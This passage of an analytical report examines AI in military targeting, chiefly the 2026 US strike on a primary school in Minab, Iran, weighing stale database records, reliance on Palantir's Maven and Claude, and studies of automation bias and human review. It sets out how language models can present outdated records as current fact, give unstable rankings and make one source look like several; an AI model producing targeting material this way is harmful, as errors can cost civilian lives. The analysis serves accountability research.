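Two of these accounts describe what Maven and Claude did together, so they do not show which system ranked a target or suggested a weapon. Only Military Times attributes the legal drafting to Claude. The accounts could all describe parts of one process, because a user can easily ask a model that summarises the documents on 50 sites to rank those sites. But the evidence that Claude summarised text is stronger than the evidence that it drafted legal justifications.

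Anthropic's model may not stay in Maven. The opinion article cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Palantir would have to remove Anthropic's technology from the system. Any language model that replaced it could make the same kinds of error.

### Errors specific to language models

None of the accounts in the table gives an error rate for Claude's summaries, rankings or legal drafts, and there appears to be no public military evaluation of a language model at these tasks. The Pentagon may have run tests and classified the results. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that simulations and operational trials only partly show how such systems fail. It wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system, including language models, until safeguards are in place. How often the following errors occur in targeting is not publicly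 known, but they all follow from how language models work.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far, so its answer can read just as well when the record behind it is wrong. Suppose a target folder lists a building as a naval barracks based on a ten-year-old report. Asked for a legal justification, the model could write that the building houses enemy personnel, that it makes an effective contribution to military action, and that destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. The draft would address both parts of the legal test but rest entirely on one old report. The model might also turn "was reported to be a barracks in 2016" into "is a barracks", dropping the date that would have given a reader reason to doubt it.

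Drafts of this kind may also weaken the lawyer's check. Someone who receives a finished justification has less reason to look for supporting facts than someone who has to write one, and so may not notice when none of those facts is recent.

Rankings can change even when the evidence stays the same. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a different order each time. Rewording the request or shuffling the list can have the same effect. For example, if a force plans to strike 1,000 of 2,000 candidate sites on the first day, and two runs of the model agree on 900 of the 1,000, each list includes 100 sites that the other omits. Which of those 200 sites are struck that day depends on which run the staff happened to use.

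Staff could find the unstable entries by repeating the request many times, but this would not expose a false record because the model would read the same record every time. A school wrongly listed as a major headquarters might rank near the top in every run.

The model's stated confidence is also hard to interpret. If it writes "high confidence" or "95 per cent", those words are part of the generated text and may reflect how analysts usually write as much as they reflect the evidence. Engineers could test such statements for accuracy, as they do with a detector's scores, but they would need many cases in which someone had established the facts on the ground.

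A language model's summary can also make one source look like several. If an imagery report, a target folder and a briefing slide all repeat the same database entry, the model may describe them as three sources that agree. Human reviewers made a similar mistake with their circular database check before the 1999 embassy bombing in Belgrade. A model could repeat it in well-written summaries of hundreds of targets in an afternoon.

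## How a school in Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. But in March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials as saying that a military inquiry had preliminarily found that American forces attacked the school after mistaking it for part of the naval base next door.

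The Pentagon has not published the full inquiry, so almost everything known about the American side comes from unnamed officials. The building's history is better established, because satellite images of it go back to 2013.

### A headquarters that became a school

The base belongs to a missile brigade in the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. In *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), Amnesty International traces how the base's layout changed. In October 2013, a single wall with guard posts and a controlled entrance enclosed the whole compound, including the building that later became the school. By October 2016, new walls separated two buildings in the north-east section from the rest of the compound. These buildings had three gates of their own, and two of the guard posts were gone. Shiva Amelirad, who represents Iran's teachers' unions abroad,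 told Amnesty that the school building had once been the compound's command headquarters. Amnesty could not establish when it became a school.

Other accounts date the walls slightly differently. BBC's *UN human rights chief calls on US to conclude probe* cites a Reuters finding that a wall already separated the building from the base in mid-2015. According to Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times, the walls and entrances were finished by 2017. These dates need not conflict, because a satellite image shows only that the work was complete by the day it was taken.

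By 2018, the site looked like a school from above. An image from that year shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings on the ground. The school was also easy to find in public sources. Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in a search of Iranian business listings.

A commercial image taken on 1 December 2025, 89 days before the strike, shows people in front of the building. The image was just within the 90-day limit that the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction set for imagery used to estimate civilian harm, though a different limit may have applied in 2026.

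The school was one of more than 30 with the same name that serve families close to the Guard or other state institutions, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Children of officers on the base studied there with local children from Minab, where most people belong to the Baluch minority.

### The note in another system

In 2019, a US intelligence analyst noted modifications to the site in a digital tool that was not linked to the main database the US military uses to develop targets. Staff also reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated that database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

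It is unclear how much the analyst had understood. Bloomberg's sources describe remarks about physical changes, while a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The wording of the note affects how serious the failure was, because someone would have had to follow up a remark about a new wall, while a remark that the building was now a primary school should have been enough to take it off the target list.

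The main database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the national register that US target folders draw on. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees it, is supposed to replace it with an automated system called MARS, but The Decoder reports that the replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked about these problems, a Defense Intelligence Agency spokesperson did not address them directly and said its analysts' work was thorough.

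An error in MIDB can carry over to the no-strike list, because staff search the database when they draft the list. At Minab, one corrected entry could have put the building on the no-strike list and left the rest of the base as a lawful target. The list was also out of date, according to Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon adviser. He told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew this, and that work on updating the list stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible.

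The age of the imagery cannot by itself explain the mistake, though press accounts tend to blame it. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the walls, gates and play markings were visible. If the figure is right, either someone looked at a picture of a school and kept the old label, or nobody looked closely at the picture. The pitch and walls could have belonged to a barracks, but three new gates and a playground would be harder to explain there.

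Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also thinks targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and recalls that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting posts. If he is right, the shortage of people to maintain target records began long before Maven became central to US planning.

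### How the record passed into the first day's strikes

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Planners at US Central Command, or Centcom, which runs American operations in the Middle East, looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that the Minab site, still classified as a Guard facility, went into Maven with other potential targets and was among those recommended for the first day.

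The reports do not make clear who or what recommended the school as a target. Maven can propose and rank targets, but staff also use it to organise targets they have chosen themselves. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, but the reports do not establish that Claude suggested the school. Albergotti thought the compound was probably already on a Centcom target list that people had compiled over decades. In that case, software did not find the site, though it may have moved it up the list.

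The attack covered more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. Planners must have chosen many of them well beforehand, so this rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each site. But the inquiry officials said the demand for a massive first blow left less time to finalise targets.

The site then went through several reviews, none of which stopped the strike. Such reviews traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school.

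Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for formal vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target record. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for the first day of a new campaign. If Centcom asked, the agencies may have confirmed the site from the same faulty record. It is also unclear whether anyone requested a computer comparison of old and new images. The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists, few of whom remained after Hegseth's cuts, never reviewed the site.

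Reports differ on who produced the coordinates. According to the BBC, The New York Times reported that Centcom officers created them from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. One official told The Intercept that another defence agency had supplied the coordinates themselves. The second account would shift some of the blame away from Centcom, but in both, the information was already out of date when the planners used it.

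### The morning of 28 February

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. US officials said air strikes began across the country at 9.45 am local time. A Minab resident told Amnesty International that school staff started calling parents at about 10, roughly 15 minutes before the authorities announced a nationwide closure. A satellite image from 10.23 shows no visible damage to the school or the base. The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10.45.

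Those 45 minutes were not enough to empty the building. Many pupils came from surrounding villages, and the resident said the principals and teachers stayed with the children whose families had not arrived. One father who lived nearby collected his 10-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

Parents gathering at the gates might have alerted someone watching live video. However, Tomahawk cruise missiles fly below the speed of sound, so they may already have been in the air by then, and the useful checks had to come earlier.

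The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said two Tomahawks hit the school building and its grounds. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September, also found that the school was hit twice. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the school building was "the intended point of impact". Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. They concluded that the first missile struck the lower floor and the second, shortly afterwards, struck the upper floor, where children had moved.

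Other accounts are less certain how many munitions hit the school. The Associated Press could not verify the number. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports at least two direct hits, based on interviews that the investigative outlet Drop Site News conducted with teachers, parents and rescuers. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, implies three.

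The evidence that American forces fired the missiles is strong. A verified video shows a Tomahawk hitting the base, and The Intercept reports that the United States was the only party to the war using that missile. Amnesty International cautioned that the missile in the video did not hit the school, and it could not verify that a Tomahawk did. But *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

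It is far more likely that the two missiles that hit the school were aimed at it than that they went astray. The school stood about 74 metres from the nearest building that the attack targeted on the base, so both missiles would have had to miss by that distance and hit the same wrong building.

The precision of the Minab strike shows that someone selected the building, but not what they believed was inside. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, took the precision as proof of intent. The Straits Times' *Tehran accuses US of ‘calculated’ assault on school* quotes his argument that attackers with the best data systems in the world could not have hit a school by accident. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a good counterexample, because accurate bombs hit a building that had been misidentified.

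### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 156 to more than 175, with the highest coming from the first weeks. Human Rights Watch (2026) and The Intercept gave at least 175 in March, while the Iranian authorities announced 168. In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists these dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher.

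After months of work, the monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and estimated the total at between 157 and 168, the Associated Press reports. This is probably the best count because it is based on named individuals and comes from outside the Iranian government. However, it still depends on information from Iran, which shut down the internet on the day of the strike and pressured bereaved families.

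The prosecutor's lower figure of 156 is credible partly because it was inconvenient for Iran, which had made 168 a national symbol. Iran's footballers wore 168 on their jackets at the World Cup that summer, after the prosecutor had announced the lower figure. The better-documented counts put the toll at 156 to 168, including at least 120 children.

### The dispute over the cause

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that people, not AI, were to blame. In his account, analysts failed to recognise changes in the satellite images and either missed public information about the school or did not add it to the database. He thought AI would be unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a closer look at the images could have prevented it.

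His account of the database has held up well. His judgement about AI is harder to accept, because it concerns what software could have done with recent images and a web search, and there is no public evidence that anyone used software that way at Minab. The full Pentagon inquiry had also only just begun, so his sources could not have known what it would find about the staff who used Maven.

In September, officials directly involved in that inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some had expected the software to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, though why they expected this is unclear. The officials described this as one of several missed opportunities. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* also lists over-reliance on AI as a contributing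 cause, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-checks the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that the earlier version had no such check or only a weak one.

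The company's denial and the officials' complaint could both be true. If Maven had no check for stale data, staff could not infer from the absence of a warning that the record was current. In that case, those who found it reassuring had misunderstood the tool, which had not malfunctioned. That explanation favors Palantir but does not fully clear it. Some of its employees work at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, and they may have been able to correct the misunderstanding. It is not publicly known whether they were aware of it.

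The officials' account also needs some caution. Although they had direct knowledge of the inquiry, which Albergotti's sources may not have had, they spoke anonymously and could not share everything they knew. The military also has some interest in sharing the blame with a contractor's software, because its own database was wrong.

Press TV relayed a CNN report that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. If those warnings covered Minab, commanders had been told about the problem and went ahead anyway, which would make misplaced trust in Maven less important. The claim deserves little weight for now, because it comes second-hand through the state broadcaster of a country at war with the United States, and the warnings may have concerned other sites.

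People reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting the record. Some of those reviews probably took place without Maven, which became central to the US military only in the year or so before the strike. Trust in Maven may explain why nobody caught the error in February 2026, but it cannot explain why the record was still wrong by then.

Without Maven, Centcom's planners would still have had access to the false record. A slower campaign might have given someone time to examine a new image, or it might only have delayed the strike by a few days. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the target list if the record had been correct. That would probably have saved the school with or without Maven.

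### The report of a commander at the site

Another possible reason for the strike is intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The UN mission concluded that the United States had relied on this intelligence without adequately verifying it, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

This seems at first to conflict with the stale-record account. Planners can put a fixed building on a target list years before a war, but intelligence on a commander's location must be recent. Anyone handling such a report in February 2026 would have had a new reason to look at the building.

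The passages that news organisations quote from the mission's report do not show which of the two explanations is correct. Both are consistent with the school building being the intended point of impact, and with the mission's conclusion that the United States acted recklessly, "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission also criticised the failure to update targeting intelligence, so its own explanation includes old data. Reuters paraphrases the finding about the commander without giving a name or the source of the intelligence.

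The mission also had limited means of learning what American analysts believed. Shalev reports that its investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. They worked from interviews, satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. These sources are good evidence of what the missiles hit and what the building looked like, but much weaker evidence of what was in classified target files. The officials who described the Pentagon inquiry were closer to those files, and they attributed the site's selection to its old classification and the priority Centcom gave to the Guard's navy.

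Both accounts could be true. If the school used to be the compound's headquarters, as Amelirad said, a record that still described it that way would have led planners to expect a commander inside. Or recent intelligence may have placed an officer somewhere in the compound, and staff may then have used the old record to decide which building he was in. Analysts could also have tracked an officer's phone to the school gate when he was dropping off his child. These are conjectures, but in all of them planners relying on an outdated description of the building would have mistaken a vague or innocent fact for a reason to bomb it.

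If the intelligence about the commander had come from software that matched a phone or a name to the building, the strike would have depended partly on an AI-supplied identification. There appears to be no public evidence of such a match.

### AI error, data error or misplaced trust

The evidence for a data error is strong. Satellite images show that the building had stopped looking like part of the base years earlier, and officials have separately told several news organisations that it was still listed as military in the target data. Misplaced trust in Maven probably contributed, but the evidence for that comes only from unnamed officials, who have not said how many people relied on the software or what they would otherwise have checked.

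No one has proven that the AI itself made an error, such as a detector labelling the school a barracks or Claude generating a false statement about it. Maven may have recommended the site because the site's record was false. The identification would then be wrong even though the system was working, and a more capable model could well have made the same recommendation from the same record.

This assessment could change depending on whether Maven's data inputs included the tool that held the analyst's 2019 note, which is not publicly known. If they did, Maven had access to evidence against its own target and did not flag it, which would make Palantir's denial much less convincing. If they did not, Maven could not have retrieved the note, although software could still have compared old and new images of the site.

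The records that would settle these questions are mostly in the Pentagon's hands:

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The site's MIDB entry, with its history of changes | How the database coded the building in February 2026, and who last confirmed the code |
| The 2019 note | Whether the analyst called the building a school, and who could read the note |
| Maven's logs | Whether a person or the software proposed the site, which inputs it used, and whether anyone dismissed a warning |
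| Any Claude prompts and answers about the site | Whether the model summarised, ranked or suggested it, and whether it left out a date |
| Requests for vetting and the replies | Whether anyone checked the intelligence against an independent source |
| The intelligence about a commander | How recent it was, and whether it concerned the school building or the whole compound |
| Palantir's contract and training material | Whether staff had good reason to expect a warning about stale data |

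Officials described the inquiry as nearly complete months before October, when Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold back the report until after the November elections. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. The Pentagon had still not given a cause by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item relaying The Atlantic.

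Maven's logs would be the most valuable of these records for judging AI's role, because they could show whether the software selected the school or only displayed a target that people had chosen years before. The MIDB entry would mostly confirm what the satellite images and the officials' accounts already suggest.

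## What human review catches and misses

Analysts, lawyers and commanders can all reject a proposed target before a strike, and armed forces treat this review as their main safeguard against error. At Minab, the school remained a target after several reviews. Whether review works depends largely on what reviewers look at and whether they have the time and authority to act on a doubt.

### What a reviewer can do

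The simplest check is to plot the coordinates on a recent image and see whether they fall on the building that the target folder describes. That would have caught the error at Kunduz but not the one at Minab, where the coordinates appear to have been right for the building but the description was wrong.

Finding an independent source, one that could be right when the record is wrong, takes more effort. A business listing, a health ministry's register of clinics or an analyst who knows the town can serve as one. A briefing slide copied from the target database is not independent, because it repeats the database's errors no matter how many people have signed it.

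Finally, a reviewer can refuse to approve the target or ask for a delay. This is easier when every reviewer must confirm the target, because a doubtful reviewer only has to withhold a signature. When a strike goes ahead unless somebody objects, the reviewer has to act, often against colleagues who have already finished their work. The 1999 Belgrade strike did not require the approval of the intelligence officer who doubted the target, and his phone calls did not stop it.

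### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It can lead an officer to approve a strike on a school because software wrongly labelled it a barracks (an error of commission) or because the software raised no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

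Human reviewers can trust an automated system too much or wrongly override it, and both errors can cause deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) contrasts over-reliance with the case of the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own judgement.

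Better software can make its users less watchful. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 200 correct recommendations has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 targets wrong and wary reviewers catch 60 of the errors, leaving 40. An improved version gets only 10 wrong, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch just one, leaving nine. The improvement is still well worth having, but a commander who assumes that reviewers still catch most errors will be too confident in the targets that pass review.

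### Testing trust with pictures of aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which the features were partly or fully hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

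In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing and training. They also randomised whether the advice was right.

People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

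These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so 25 per cent is not an error rate. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser who might know more, so the experiment is better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who relies on it too much.

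The newer experiment by Kahn and her co-authors addresses errors more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Looking only at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer, they reported these results:

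| Response to AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages in the first row are low partly because they are shares of all the trials counted, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, according to the study's statistical model.

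The second row probably exaggerates distrust. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the count for cadets is 516, nearly all of the roughly 524 trials in which they would have received AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions). The count therefore seems to include trials in which cadets already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The researchers also caution that keeping a first answer may reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the algorithm.

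The cadets were better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 per cent correct in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public sample. Even after the researchers adjusted for this, the cadets followed wrong advice less often. Training in AI may be part of the reason, but the study cannot prove it. The public sample also answered in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made no significant difference. Officers who hear that a targeting system has been thoroughly tested will probably defer to it more, which is dangerous if it was tested on vehicles in the desert and they use it on buildings in a city.

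### Soldiers deciding whether to strike

Two other experiments came closer to decisions about force. In one, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (2024), Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a stranger approached friendly troops, and the trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of an object detector, and some of the labels were wrong.

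The labels made no significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. In one set of clips, trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so they tended to shoot when they should have held fire. Correct labels did not measurably help. The result recalls the strike on Nasser Hospital, where Israeli soldiers attacked what they took to be a Hamas camera.

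The trainees may have ignored the labels altogether because the researchers had told them the labels could be wrong. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits its conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in what they see for themselves. Someone looking at a roof cannot see whether the rooms below are classrooms, so reviewers of fixed targets may depend on a label far more than these trainees did.

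The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause high collateral damage. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the recommendation.

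This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. But being willing to approve a target is different from being able to find mistakes. A participant who trusts a human analyst more than an algorithm would more readily approve a strike on a school if the analyst, rather than the algorithm, had mislabelled it. Explanations help only if they contain evidence that bears on the error. At Minab, an explanation that cited the site's entry in the target database would have made the false identification look better supported.

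Research outside the military is mixed on whether an AI's explanations help the people reviewing its output. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, cites work on disinformation in which written explanations made non-experts more accurate but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. In the studies the paper reviews, having people decide before they see the AI's advice is more promising. A targeting officer could, for example, write down what a building appears to be before seeing the software's label.

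*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, includes the abstract of the Israeli study. One commenter, who had gone through the paper's tables, wrote that vengeful feelings towards the enemy were associated with higher approval of strikes. If so, the Israeli officer who distrusted grieving soldiers' judgement had identified a real weakness of human reviewers. Another commenter wondered whether the participants would have behaved differently if nobody had been studying them.

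### From a survey to a targeting cell

Shereshevsky stresses that his is a single study with clear limitations. The most important difference between these experiments and the work of a targeting cell may be how often the advice is wrong. Half the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, whereas an officer using a mature system could see hundreds of sound recommendations before a bad one. The 2016 review found the most automation bias when systems were consistently accurate, so the experiments may underestimate the problem.

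The experiments could also overestimate it. An officer who approves a strike on a school may have to live with the deaths and face an investigation, whereas misidentifying an aircraft in a 12-minute volunteer survey harms nobody. Military staff can also call a colleague or order another image, which the experiments did not allow.

None of the aircraft experiments tested errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. This gap is serious because officials say that some US staff expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. A cadet who rejects a wrong label might still take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more experienced officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but he measured their trust in AI for strategic decisions rather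 than whether they would notice an error.

The experiments test individuals, but the worst reliance on AI may come from orders. Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that a military could instruct its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer following that instruction would not be showing automation bias, and training in scepticism would do little good. Several of the Israeli officers' accounts of Lavender fit this description, since they say the military approved sweeping use of the system's lists after one sample check.

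More broadly, people may add little in the cases where the AI fails. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a non-military study, found that one form of AI assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI answered correctly. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The 122 questions were chosen because confidence in the answers was low, so the results are weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

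### Why adding reviewers may not help

Adding reviewers helps a great deal if they make their mistakes independently. If three such reviewers each catch half of all errors, an error has a 12.5 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of getting past all three.

Reviewers miss more errors if they all rely on the same record. Suppose that 80 per cent of errors lie in a database that none of the reviewers questions. Those errors all get through, along with 12.5 per cent of the other 20 per cent (2.5 per cent of the total), so the reviewers miss 82.5 per cent of all errors.

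In general, if r is the share of errors in the trusted record, c is the chance that a reviewer catches any other error, and n is the number of reviewers, then

share missed = r + (1 − r) × (1 − c)ⁿ

More reviewers or better ones can shrink only the second part of the sum. The table applies the formula to a list of 1,000 targets of which 20 are wrong:

| Review | Errors missed | Wrong targets left |
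|---|---|---|
| Three independent reviewers, each catching half | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| Three reviewers who trust the same record | 82.5% | 16.5 |
| Ten reviewers who trust the same record | 80.0% | 16 |
| Three who trust the record but catch 90% of other errors | 80.0% | 16 |
| Three who trust the record, plus an outside check that finds half of its errors | 42.5% | 8.5 |

Seven extra reviewers save half a target on average, while one mediocre check against outside information saves eight. These figures assume that 80 per cent of targeting errors lie in shared records. Nobody appears to have published the real share, but the outside check still saves more targets as long as that share is large.

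Minab is close to the second row. The New Indian Express, relaying Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high at every stage. A commander could easily have taken the reviewers' agreement as confirmation, when each was repeating the database's classification.

People also find it harder to trust a correct doubt when other sources agree against it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams answered questions with help from several AI systems. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct first answer 1.7 per cent of the time overall, but more than 10 per cent of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. The task was harmless, but an analyst who suspects that a barracks is a school may feel similar pressure if an object detector, a language model and two colleagues all label it a barracks.

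Reviewers may also check less carefully when they know that others will look. Dobos and his colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people feel less responsible for a decision because they share it with a machine or a chain of command. One diligent reviewer might miss 30 per cent of errors. Three less careful reviewers who each miss 70 per cent would together miss 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so a target folder with their three signatures would be slightly less reliable than one signed only by the diligent reviewer.

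The remedy is to give reviewers different evidence and tasks. One might look only at recent images, without seeing the site's label, while another searches public sources for civilian use. They would still miss some of the same things, but an outdated database entry could no longer mislead them all.

### What a reviewer can check in 20 seconds

Kahn and her co-authors dispute the Israeli officers' account of spending about 20 seconds on each Lavender target. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender probably reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. Quick approvals are compatible with such agreed levels, since an officer whose commanders accept a 10 per cent error rate has less reason to spend long on any one name.

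The following are rough estimates of what one person could check, assuming that the software and existing images are already open:

| Time per target | Possible checks |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | The name or label, the date of the record, and whether the coordinates fall on a building |
| 3 minutes | One recent image against the description on file |
| 30 minutes | Several dated images, the no-strike list, public maps and business listings |
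| A day or more | New images of people using the building, the agency that holds the record, and someone who knows the area |

In 20 seconds, a reviewer could notice that a record was ten years old but could not find out whether it was still accurate. For a Lavender target, the reviewer could read a name and perhaps a score in that time. Checking whether the man still had the phone the software had used to identify him, or who else was in his house, would take much longer.

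The number of targets does not fully explain such short reviews. Lavender's list reportedly peaked at 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 officers working eight hours a day could finish in 39 days. An army fighting for many months had time for that, though it would have had to accept fewer strikes in the first weeks.

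The time reported for the US campaign in Iran is for preparing target lists, not verifying the targets. Maven largely cut that preparation to several minutes, and according to the Los Angeles Times, this work includes assessing how each target serves the operation's aims. If "several minutes" means five, a list of 1,000 targets took 0.3 seconds per target. No person can check anything at that speed, but the staff could in principle have used the time they saved to look at the evidence.

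It is not publicly known whether they did. The New Indian Express reports that more than 1,000 potential targets needed assessment and approval within days. If 20 analysts had worked ten hours a day for three days, each target could have had 36 minutes of one analyst's time, which is enough to look at recent images and search for a school. A single commander reviewing all 1,000 on the same schedule would have had less than two minutes for each. The commander has more authority than the analysts but much less time per target, and so depends almost completely on their work.

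Armed forces can also use faster software to cut staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, recall a demonstration in which 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to do work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Most of those 2,000 were probably not checking for civilian sites, but a smaller team has fewer people who might remember visiting a building or notice that a photograph looks old.

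Shereshevsky considers scale a deeper risk than automation bias. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to attack them all, and he argues that faster targeting weakens this restraint. To illustrate, he compares a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with software that could generate 50 in a day. He acknowledges that his argument is theoretical. If he is right, even perfect reviewers would not prevent the extra destruction, because it would come from attacks on lawful targets and their job is to remove unlawful ones.

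### Rules on human control

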